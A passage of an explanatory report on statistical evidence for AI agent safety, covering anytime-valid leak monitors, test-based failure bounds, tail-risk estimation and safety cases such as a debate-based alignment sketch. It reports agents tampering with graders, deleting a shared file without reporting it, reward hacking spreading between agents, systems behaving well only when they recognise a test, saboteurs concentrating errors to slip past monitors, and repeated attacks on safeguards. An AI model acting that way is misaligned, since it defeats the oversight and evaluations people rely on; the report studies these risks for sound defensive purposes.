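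Tasks don't have to be independent, but the chance of a leak in the next task must be at most 0.1% whatever has happened so far. An overall chance of 0.1% for each task is not enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues show the problem with a bet that an agent succeeds more than half the time. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the agent will succeed at everything or fail at everything. Each task then has a 50% chance of success overall. But if the toss makes the agent succeed, a score that grows by half with every success passes 20 after eight tasks, so the chance of a false result is 50% instead of the intended 5%.

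### Choosing the bet

The 5% limit on false alarms holds for any bet of this kind, but a poorly chosen one can make the monitor slow or useless. In the example, one leak raises the score enough to offset about 401 tasks without one, so the score tends to grow only if the leak rate is above about 0.25%. An agent that leaks in 0.2% of tasks leaks at twice the allowed rate, yet its score tends towards zero and the alarm will probably never sound.

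An attacker who knows the bet can exploit this gap. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that a monitor with a single fixed bet can allow excess harm that grows in proportion to time. The solution is to divide the stake among several suspected rates and add up the results. With ten equal bets, any one of them reaching 200 triggers the alarm. The delay this adds is small compared with the delay from a badly chosen bet. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average time to a result ranged from 14.6 tasks with a good bet to 403.9 with a poor one.

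A long good record causes a similar problem. After 30 days without a leak, the office agent's score is so close to zero that it would take 77 leaks in quick succession to trigger the alarm. The company can avoid this by keeping part of the stake for bets that start later. For example, it could set aside 1/2 of the stake for day 1, 1/6 for day 2, 1/12 for day 3 and so on, using fractions that add up to 1. The bet that starts on day 31 then has 1/992 of the stake, and seven leaks in quick succession are enough to trigger the alarm.

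### Confidence sequences and what they cost

The same idea gives a range for the leak rate. The company keeps a separate score for every possible rate, each testing the claim that this is the true rate, and discards a rate for good when its score reaches 20. The true rate is among the candidates, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded. The ranges that remain after each task form a confidence sequence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the difference from ordinary confidence intervals is the position of "for every":

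> ordinary intervals: for every *n*, P(the range after *n* tasks contains the true rate) ≥ 95%
>
> confidence sequence: P(for every *n*, the range after *n* tasks contains the true rate) ≥ 95%

The price is a wider range. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96/√*n* on each side of the average. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for a confidence sequence, which at the 95% level is

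> 1.7 × √((log log 2*n* + 3.84) / *n*)

This range is 2.15 times as wide as the ordinary one after 10,000 observations and 2.21 times as wide after a million. A more elaborate version stays within twice the ordinary width for a very wide span of sample sizes. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a range twice as wide needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

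Behera and Payal measured how many fewer decisions a monitor can make when its bounds must hold at every look. They simulated systems whose harm rate for some group of users was slightly above or below a limit of 15%, and varied the size of the gap, the rarity of the group and the share of outcomes that the monitor could see. With up to 20,000 observations, ordinary intervals, which are valid only for a single look planned in advance, could reliably separate safe from harmful systems in 12 of 18 settings. One kind of confidence sequence could do so in nine, and a simpler, more cautious kind in four.

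The company that wanted to launch on the first good evening can now do so legitimately. It tests the claim that the leak rate is *at least* 0.1% by betting on a lower rate, such as 0.01%. Each task without a leak then multiplies the score by about 1.0009, and each leak divides it by 10. The score reaches 20 after 3,327 tasks without a leak, compared with 2,995 for a single planned test. Each leak adds about 2,560 tasks to the wait.

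### An audit that chooses its own test cases

Auditors of language models often decide what to test next, and when to stop, from the results so far. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) used betting scores to make such audits rigorous. They tested the claim that a system has no "failure mode", meaning a group of cases that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which accuracy falls below a threshold. Before each test, the auditor bets on a group it suspects. If the claim is true, no choice of groups can make the score grow on average.

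The researchers first simulated systems that answered science questions and gave some of the systems a weakness in chemistry. They ran each audit 100 times. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor that learned from each result needed more cases, but did much better than auditors with a fixed plan. The best score used an adjustable bet and kept some stakes back for later, which helped because the auditor needed time to find the weak area.

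They then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The threshold for agreement was 83%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the list of categories.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system to be free of failure modes only if the auditor, given unlimited tests, is sure to find any that exist. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't quantify the evidence from a pass after 50 or 500 tests.

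### Harm that the monitor misses or finds too late

A monitor of this kind can react only after harm has happened, so it isn't enough for a harm that the company can't accept even once. With the bet in the example, the alarm can't sound before the second leak. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* reports a test with 48 deployments of agents under attack. A monitor with several bets reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, partly by ending 45 of the runs, which also ended the useful work.

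The monitor also counts only the leaks that someone notices. If the company notices one leak in five, an agent that leaks in 0.5% of tasks appears to leak in 0.1%, which is within the limit. The alarm then has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding. The company may also take months to notice a leak if it finds out only when a client complains.

Some monitors avoid this delay by using another model's judgement of each response as the agent writes it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that use betting scores with a simple rule that raises the alarm when the judged probability of safety falls below a fixed threshold. On maths problems, the betting monitors caught more wrong answers, but the simple rule raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the answer. One betting monitor also exceeded its limit on false alarms in some settings.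 The quality of the judgements mattered more than the choice of monitor. Monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset using a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using a general-purpose classifier.

If the leak rate changes over time, the confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues remain valid, but they then cover the average rate so far. Suppose the office agent leaks in 0.05% of its first 100,000 tasks, and then an update raises the rate to 1%. After another 1,000 tasks, the average is still only about 0.06%, although the current rate is ten times the limit. Behera and Payal instead assume a stable rate within each group of users, and their guarantee no longer applies if that rate changes. The company can start a new sequence after each update it knows about, or use bets that start later to detect other changes.

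Monitoring can also test directly for changes in behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's outputs before and after a change, with an adjustable tolerance for small differences. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts. It can run before the new version reaches any users. A change it detects isn't necessarily harmful.

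### Two meanings of "anytime"

An anytime-valid bound limits the chance that a statistical conclusion is ever wrong. The term is easy to misread as "safe at any time", which better describes an anytime constraint, since that limits harm at every step of every episode. The name of the field, "safe anytime-valid inference", adds to the confusion. By "safe", Ramdas and colleagues mean that researchers can stop or continue an experiment whenever they like without invalidating the result.

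A monitor can be anytime-valid and still give no protection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the term by the probability of a false alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm qualifies. Even a good monitor should not raise an alarm while the failure rate is within its limit. At a limit of 0.1%, the office agent could leak in 365 tasks a year on average without warranting an alarm.

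A favourable result can also remain in place after a system's performance gets worse. In the software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, an agent that earns a reliability certificate keeps it permanently, which they confirmed by feeding in 340 failures in a row. This is statistically correct, because the certificate rejects only the claim that the agent's chance of success never rose above the limit. But a customer who takes it as evidence of the agent's current reliability could be misled.

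## What test results show about failure rates

A company can monitor an agent only once the agent is in use. Before that, it has to rely mostly on tests, which usually produce a single score.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a score for how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that grades their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

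The score is therefore an average over the chosen scenarios and over repeated runs of each one. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would make the score more precise but wouldn't show how the agent behaves in other scenarios. A score of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should expect the second agent to cheat at a rate closer to 20%.

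The score also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A run with a harmless shortcut would count the same. The company with the office agent can't multiply 0.8% by its 365,000 tasks a year and expect 2,920 cases of cheating, because its tasks aren't a sample from Gray Swan's scenarios.

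The comparison between models is more informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%, so one or two unusual scenarios can't explain its high score.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company tests the office agent on *N* tasks and finds no leaks. If the tasks are independent and come from the same mix as real work, an agent that leaks with probability *p* per task has a (1 − *p*)ᴺ chance of a clean result. To get a 95% upper bound on the leak rate, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

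> (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05
>
> *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*N*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%. As with any confidence bound, the 95% refers to how often the method produces a bound that holds, not to the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 0.3%.

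To keep the chance of any leak in a year to 1%, the office agent's leak rate must be at most about one in 36.5 million. By the rule of three, the company would need about 109 million tests without a leak to support that claim, which is equivalent to 300 years of the agent's normal work. The factor of 300 is the same for any workload, because it is 3 divided by the 1% risk. If one test produces a leak, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the company would need about 173 million tests in total.

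With 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel, each doing 1,000 tasks a day, 109 million tests take 11 days. But the company receives only 365,000 real requests a year. It could run each of last year's requests 300 times, which would show how the agent's random choices affect the outcome but would not test any new requests. If some rare kind of request always causes a leak, and none arrived last year, all 109 million tests would miss it. For leaks of this kind, *N* is 365,000 and the bound is only about one in 122,000.

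### Why tests can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

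The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

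Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests from before the fix count fully only if the company is sure that the fix made nothing worse.

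Systems that people use rarely but can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. The exception doesn't apply to the office agent, because it handles 1,000 tasks a day.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive this formula:

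> P(no failure during a further time *t*, after none in time *T*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

After one year without a leak, the office agent has a 50% chance of another clean year. For a 99% chance, the company would need 99 clean years first. The 300 years above came from the rule of three, which requires 95% confidence that the leak rate is low enough. This formula gives a lower figure because it averages over all the rates the observer considers possible.

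### Replies from prior evidence

Most observers start with some opinion of the system. The company may know that a careful team built it, that earlier versions worked well, or that engineers have proved some of its properties. Assessors can combine such evidence with test results by starting from a prior probability, which they assign before testing.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method's track record would close the gap. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far from certainty even if the new project resembles the old ones. They also show that an assessor who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, but tests for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the claim before testing.

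The most promising reply concerns programs that may have no faults at all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that good engineering practice is evidence for the probability that a program has no faults, which they called its "probability of perfection", rather than for any particular failure rate. They still thought their original message was right, but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show.

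Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a cautious way to use such a probability. Let *f* be the prior probability that a program has no faults, and let *b* be the highest acceptable failure rate. The assessor assumes that a faulty program fails at a rate just above *b*, because among unacceptable programs that one is the hardest to expose by testing. After *N* independent clean tests, the probability that the program meets the limit is at least

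> *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)ᴺ)

With *b* at one in 36.5 million, reaching 95% takes about 77 million clean tests if *f* is 70% and about 27 million if *f* is 90%. The result is a probability that this program meets the limit, which the rule of three can't provide, but it depends on the choice of *f*.

A single failure in testing proves that the program has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates how this affects long-run claims. If testing produces no failures, the guaranteed probability that all future uses succeed never falls below the probability that the program is fault-free, however many uses there are. After one failure, the guaranteed probability shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows.

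This approach suits the gateway, the short program that checks the office agent's outgoing mail, but not the language model behind the agent, which normally gives every possible text some chance of appearing. Salako and Zhao likewise say that software for self-driving cars can't be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

Developers can also increase use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a fleet of self-driving cars starts with limited use, and each period of safe driving supports a stronger claim about the next. Staging limits the damage from an early failure, but without prior evidence it doesn't make a failure less likely. By the formula from 1993, an agent with a clean record still has a 50% chance of failing before that record doubles in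 length, however many stages the company uses.

### Consistency and repeated attempts

Suppose two models each answer 90% of test questions correctly, and a tester asks every question eight times. The first model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, while the second makes errors at random, with a 10% chance on each try. Although their single-try scores are the same, the first model gets all eight tries right on 90% of questions and the second on only about 43% (0.9⁸).

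Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across both repeated tries and variants. Each of the five got at least some tries right in every group, so their errors came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of the skill.

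The gap was much wider for some other models. One got some right answers in almost every group but was consistent in only 18.6% of them. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary easy questions.

The number of attempts matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

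Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The table shows what those rates would imply for attackers who keep trying, if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% |
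| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% |

The real figures could be lower or higher. If the 1.4% came from a few requests that always get through, repeating any other request would achieve nothing. If attackers learn from their failures, later attempts will do better than the first. To find out, testers have to make many attempts at each goal and report the share of goals they reach after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

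### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. Jones and colleagues also use how close each test came to failing. Even when a model refuses a request, testers can often calculate its chance of answering from the probabilities it gives to each word. They can then measure how fast the highest chances grow as they try more requests, and extend that trend to larger numbers of requests.

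Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 10⁻⁸ for the top 1% and at least 10⁻⁶ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, which is a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks it by the same factor:

| Share of requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
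| Top 0.1% | 6 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.01% | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Top 0.001% | 3.375 | 1 in 2,400 |

The last two rows are forecasts. In a deployment with 100,000 requests, the riskiest request would have roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the test, and a result from the statistics of extreme values explains why the trend should often hold.

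Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance that any one of 90,000 requests would produce the instructions, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

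Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to work out. In a smaller test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one request would get such an answer more than half the time.

In a year, the office agent handles 365 times as many requests as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues tried forecasts for up to 1,000 times the test size, a range that includes the office agent but falls far short of a chatbot with billions of requests a day. They also assumed that real requests come from the same mix as test requests, and attackers can easily change that mix. Unlike the rule of three, a forecast has no guaranteed confidence level.

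### Estimating tiny probabilities

Another approach makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards harmful answers and samples from the steered version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to write it. This is called importance sampling:

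> estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under original model / probability under steered model)

If 10% of the steered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the steered model would include about 100 harmful ones, while the same number from the original model would almost certainly include none. The estimate leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the steered model never produces.

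The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate failure rates without having to find any failures. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal signals are all high at once. If each signal is high for one input in 100, and the signals are independent, the probability that all 20 are high is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could find such an input by sampling, but the calculation needs only data on each signal separately. But if the 20 signals always rise together, the probability is one in 100.

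To apply this to a whole network, the researchers describe the inputs by a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. They then calculate approximately how each layer changes that distribution, and use the final one to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. Each step adds some error, and the curve can fit well overall while fitting poorly in the rare cases that matter most.

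*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two kinds of methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular word or word fragment, given inputs from a precisely defined mix. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, did best. A method that extrapolates from the network's internal values came second, and both did better than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its newer methods haven't beaten importance sampling either.

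The independence assumption remains a weak point. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method it examines splits the network's internal values for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million combinations, enough to include very rare ones. But the method only ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. If they are related in some other way, many of the combinations could never occur in the real network, and the estimate can be wrong.

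### When one failure leads to others

The rule of three also requires independent tests, and tests of agents that work together may not be independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test, and they were instructed not to write code just to pass that test.

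In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a teammate's cheat listed as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected nearly all the cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

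A failure rate for single agents can therefore be a poor predictor of how teams will behave. Testing connected agents also provides less evidence than testing the same number of independent ones. Suppose a company tests 12 networks of 256 agents and sees no cheating. If all 3,072 agents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the cheating rate would be about 0.1%. If cheating by one agent always spread through its whole network, the company would have only 12 independent tests, and the upper bound on the chance of cheating in a network would be 22%.

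Small changes in the instructions can affect cheating as much as teammates can. Vaid found that 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence and with no earlier work to look at. A test whose instructions differ slightly from those in real use could miss most of the cheating.

Failures can also be linked without any contact between systems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

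Salako and Zhao show that, under cautious assumptions, an assessor who suspects that test results are linked can become more confident in a system at first and then less confident as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean run could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking program misses failures. A real chance that the program has no faults prevents the fall, but confidence still levels off. If the assessor gives a 70% chance to the program having no faults and a 10% chance to successive results being positively linked, confidence levels off at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, so no number of clean tests can bring it to 95%.

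A few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests can detect a failure and that one result doesn't simply repeat the last.

### Systems that recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center worries about a system that has harmful aims but hides them whenever it suspects that it is in training. Even extensive testing might find nothing wrong with such a system.

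Suppose the office agent recognises 90% of tests and never leaks in those. Then only about 100 of 1,000 clean tests are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its leak rate is about 3% instead of 0.3%. If the agent recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour outside them. The company usually doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, so it can't make this correction exactly. It can make tests harder to recognise by using real past requests and real mailboxes, with outgoing mail blocked.

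The Alignment Research Center suggests that estimating tiny probabilities could help detect a harmful system that behaves well when it recognises a test. Even a system that is very good at spotting tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally. Its chance of harmful behaviour in tests would therefore be higher than a harmless system's, though still far too small for ordinary testing to detect. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires methods that work on large models, and the experiments so far have used small ones.

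### "None found" and "none exists"

An agent that leaks in one task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a leak. Finding no failures therefore doesn't show that there are none, although people often assume it does. Even under ideal test conditions, 1,000 tests without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of 0.3%, which for the office agent means about 1,095 tasks with leaks a year.

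Measured failure rates also depend on who or what checks for failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its tests of AI agents. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model may have missed some cases. The US standards agency NIST likewise describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

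If a checker misses a random half of all leaks, the company can correct for this by doubling the bound from 3/*N* to 6/*N*. Doubling isn't enough if the checker always misses one kind of leak, such as salary figures retyped into an email. The agent could leak salary figures this way in every task, and the test would still find no leaks.

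## Safety cases that combine guarantees of different forms

When the company decides whether to deploy the office agent, it may have clean test results, a proof about the mail gateway and a plan for monitoring leaks. None of these alone shows whether the agent is safe enough. A safety case connects such evidence to one claim about the whole system. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

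### From a top claim to subclaims

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the office agent will not leak a client's contract this year". The writers break it into smaller and smaller subclaims until evidence directly supports each of the lowest ones. At every step, they explain why the lower claims support the higher one. If the lower claims don't logically imply the higher one, the writers add a side claim that nothing important is missing. They also list "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the argument, and explain how they have dealt with each one.

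*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide for AI developers, recommends examining how each part of a system could cause harm alone, then how the parts could cause harm together. The office agent's language model might be harmless without a mail connection, and the gateway might work perfectly on marked files. Together they could still leak a contract if the model copies the contract's text into an unmarked file.

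Subclaims often take different forms, and the top claim can promise no more than they jointly support. Suppose the company's case rests on three:

- For every input: the gateway never forwards a marked file to an unapproved address.
- On average: staff mark 99.9% of confidential files.
- Eventually: a program that searches for unmarked files will have found them all.

Suppose also that the agent tries to send a confidential file to an unapproved address ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those files is unmarked, the company should expect 3.65 leaks a year, even though the proof about the gateway is correct. The true number could be much higher, because 99.9% is an average over all confidential files, not just the ones the agent mishandles. If staff forget to mark the same unusual files that confuse the agent, most of the 3,650 attempts could succeed. The claim about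 the search program doesn't lower either figure for this year, because it has no deadline.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute worked through a much more ambitious example in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent is somewhat better at this than people are, so people can't reliably judge its work. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

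The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. (Another copy of the model answers staff questions and needs a separate, similar argument.)

The developers train the agent through debates between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover splits its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. The debate follows a single line of these claims down to a question that a human judge, or a model imitating one, can settle. The outcome determines the models' rewards. The developers aim to design the game so that honesty is the best strategy for both models. Training should then bring them to an equilibrium, where neither can raise its expected reward by changing its policy.

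Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that strong performance in training implies approximate alignment (the system mostly does what its developers intend). Elsewhere in this report, the phrase refers to a promise about unlimited time or data, whereas the debate argument is meant to give an error rate for a system that has finished its initial training.

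The case rests on four claims, and each has a different form:

| Claim | Form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A fact about one training run | Whether the models held back during training |
| At any such equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | A proof for every equilibrium, about an average over questions | Which questions the agent gets wrong |
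| Online training keeps the error rate below ε during deployment | An average over time | Bursts of errors before retraining takes effect |
| The setting tolerates an error rate of ε | A worst case over what the errors could do | Whether the errors could all fall in one run |

Averages matter from the start because an equilibrium depends on expected reward. A model that plays badly on one question in 10,000 loses almost no expected reward, so it can still be at an approximate equilibrium.

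The proof that errors are rare is indirect, because nobody can check all the agent's answers. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a judge settling each line of argument. Such a debate would be impractical to run, so the developers would have to prove that the real debate gives nearly the same answers, and argue separately that the exhaustive debate is usually right.

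Buhl and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the agent uses each of its errors to do as much damage as possible. They argue that sabotaging a paper takes at least *Z* bad actions, because a separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The agent must also be unable to take *Z* bad actions in one run.

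This last step needs ε to limit the errors in each run, not just the average across runs. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and *Z* is 100. An agent could take 100 bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, and with two runs a day it could sabotage 73 papers a year. If errors were independent, a run with 100 bad actions would be practically impossible, since the expected number is 10. But the pessimistic assumption rules out treating errors as independent, because a capable saboteur would concentrate them.

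Retraining doesn't fully close this gap, because it corrects only the errors that the debates catch. Buhl and colleagues worry most about harmful actions that the AI chooses because the debates would miss them.

### When a few bad decisions can't do much harm

The claims about online training and the setting both rely on an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His post *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so only average behaviour over a long time counts. An AI system may do badly when its inputs change, but its developers can collect the new cases and retrain it before the damage adds up. Low stakes also require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people.

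Low-stakes doesn't mean harmless. Christiano points out that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, including its later consequences, if the system behaves well afterwards.
- *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results.
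- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

> ρ × *k* × √*T*

This is a regret bound, a limit on the total loss during learning. With ρ = 1, *k* = 100 and *T* = 1,000,000, it comes to 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Four times as many decisions would halve the limit per decision.

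The office agent's bound depends heavily on the delay before retraining. If the company retrains the agent every night, *k* is 1,000. Over a year's 365,000 tasks, counting each as one decision, the bound is about 604,000ρ. The agent can't lose more than 365,000ρ in that time, so the bound is too loose to be useful for the first year. If the company retrains it every hour, *k* is about 42 and the bound falls to roughly 25,000ρ, or 0.07ρ per task.

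The bound also guarantees nothing when one decision can be catastrophic. Suppose the whole deployment in the million-decision example is worth 1,000,000. If one decision can cause a loss of 10 instead of 1, the bound is 1,000,000, which allows the loss of everything. If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound is 100 billion.

The loss per decision would still approach zero as *T* grows, but reaching 0.1 would take 10¹⁸ decisions. The office agent would need about 2.7 trillion years to make that many, and a single catastrophe could end the deployment on the first day.

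An office agent that only files documents probably meets the low-stakes condition, because staff can move a misplaced file, but an agent that can email the whole client database to a stranger doesn't. The company can reduce ρ by limiting each email to one file, which may help more than better training.

Even in a low-stakes setting, the bound is still a goal for neural networks and has not been proved. It holds for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex. Christiano expects similar behaviour anyway, because trouble finding the best settings should affect aligned and unaligned models alike. He reports that the experiments known at the time broadly fit this view.

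The bound also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Debate provides an imperfect one, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound with an extra term:

> ρ × *k* × √*T* + ρ × ε′ × *T*

The extra term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, *k* = 100 and ε′ = 1%, it adds 10,000 after a million decisions, a tenth of the original term. The two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and the extra term is larger from then on. The bound on the loss per decision never falls below 0.01.

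### What the debate case still lacks

Buhl and colleagues state plainly that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They identify three main conditions that developers would have to meet.

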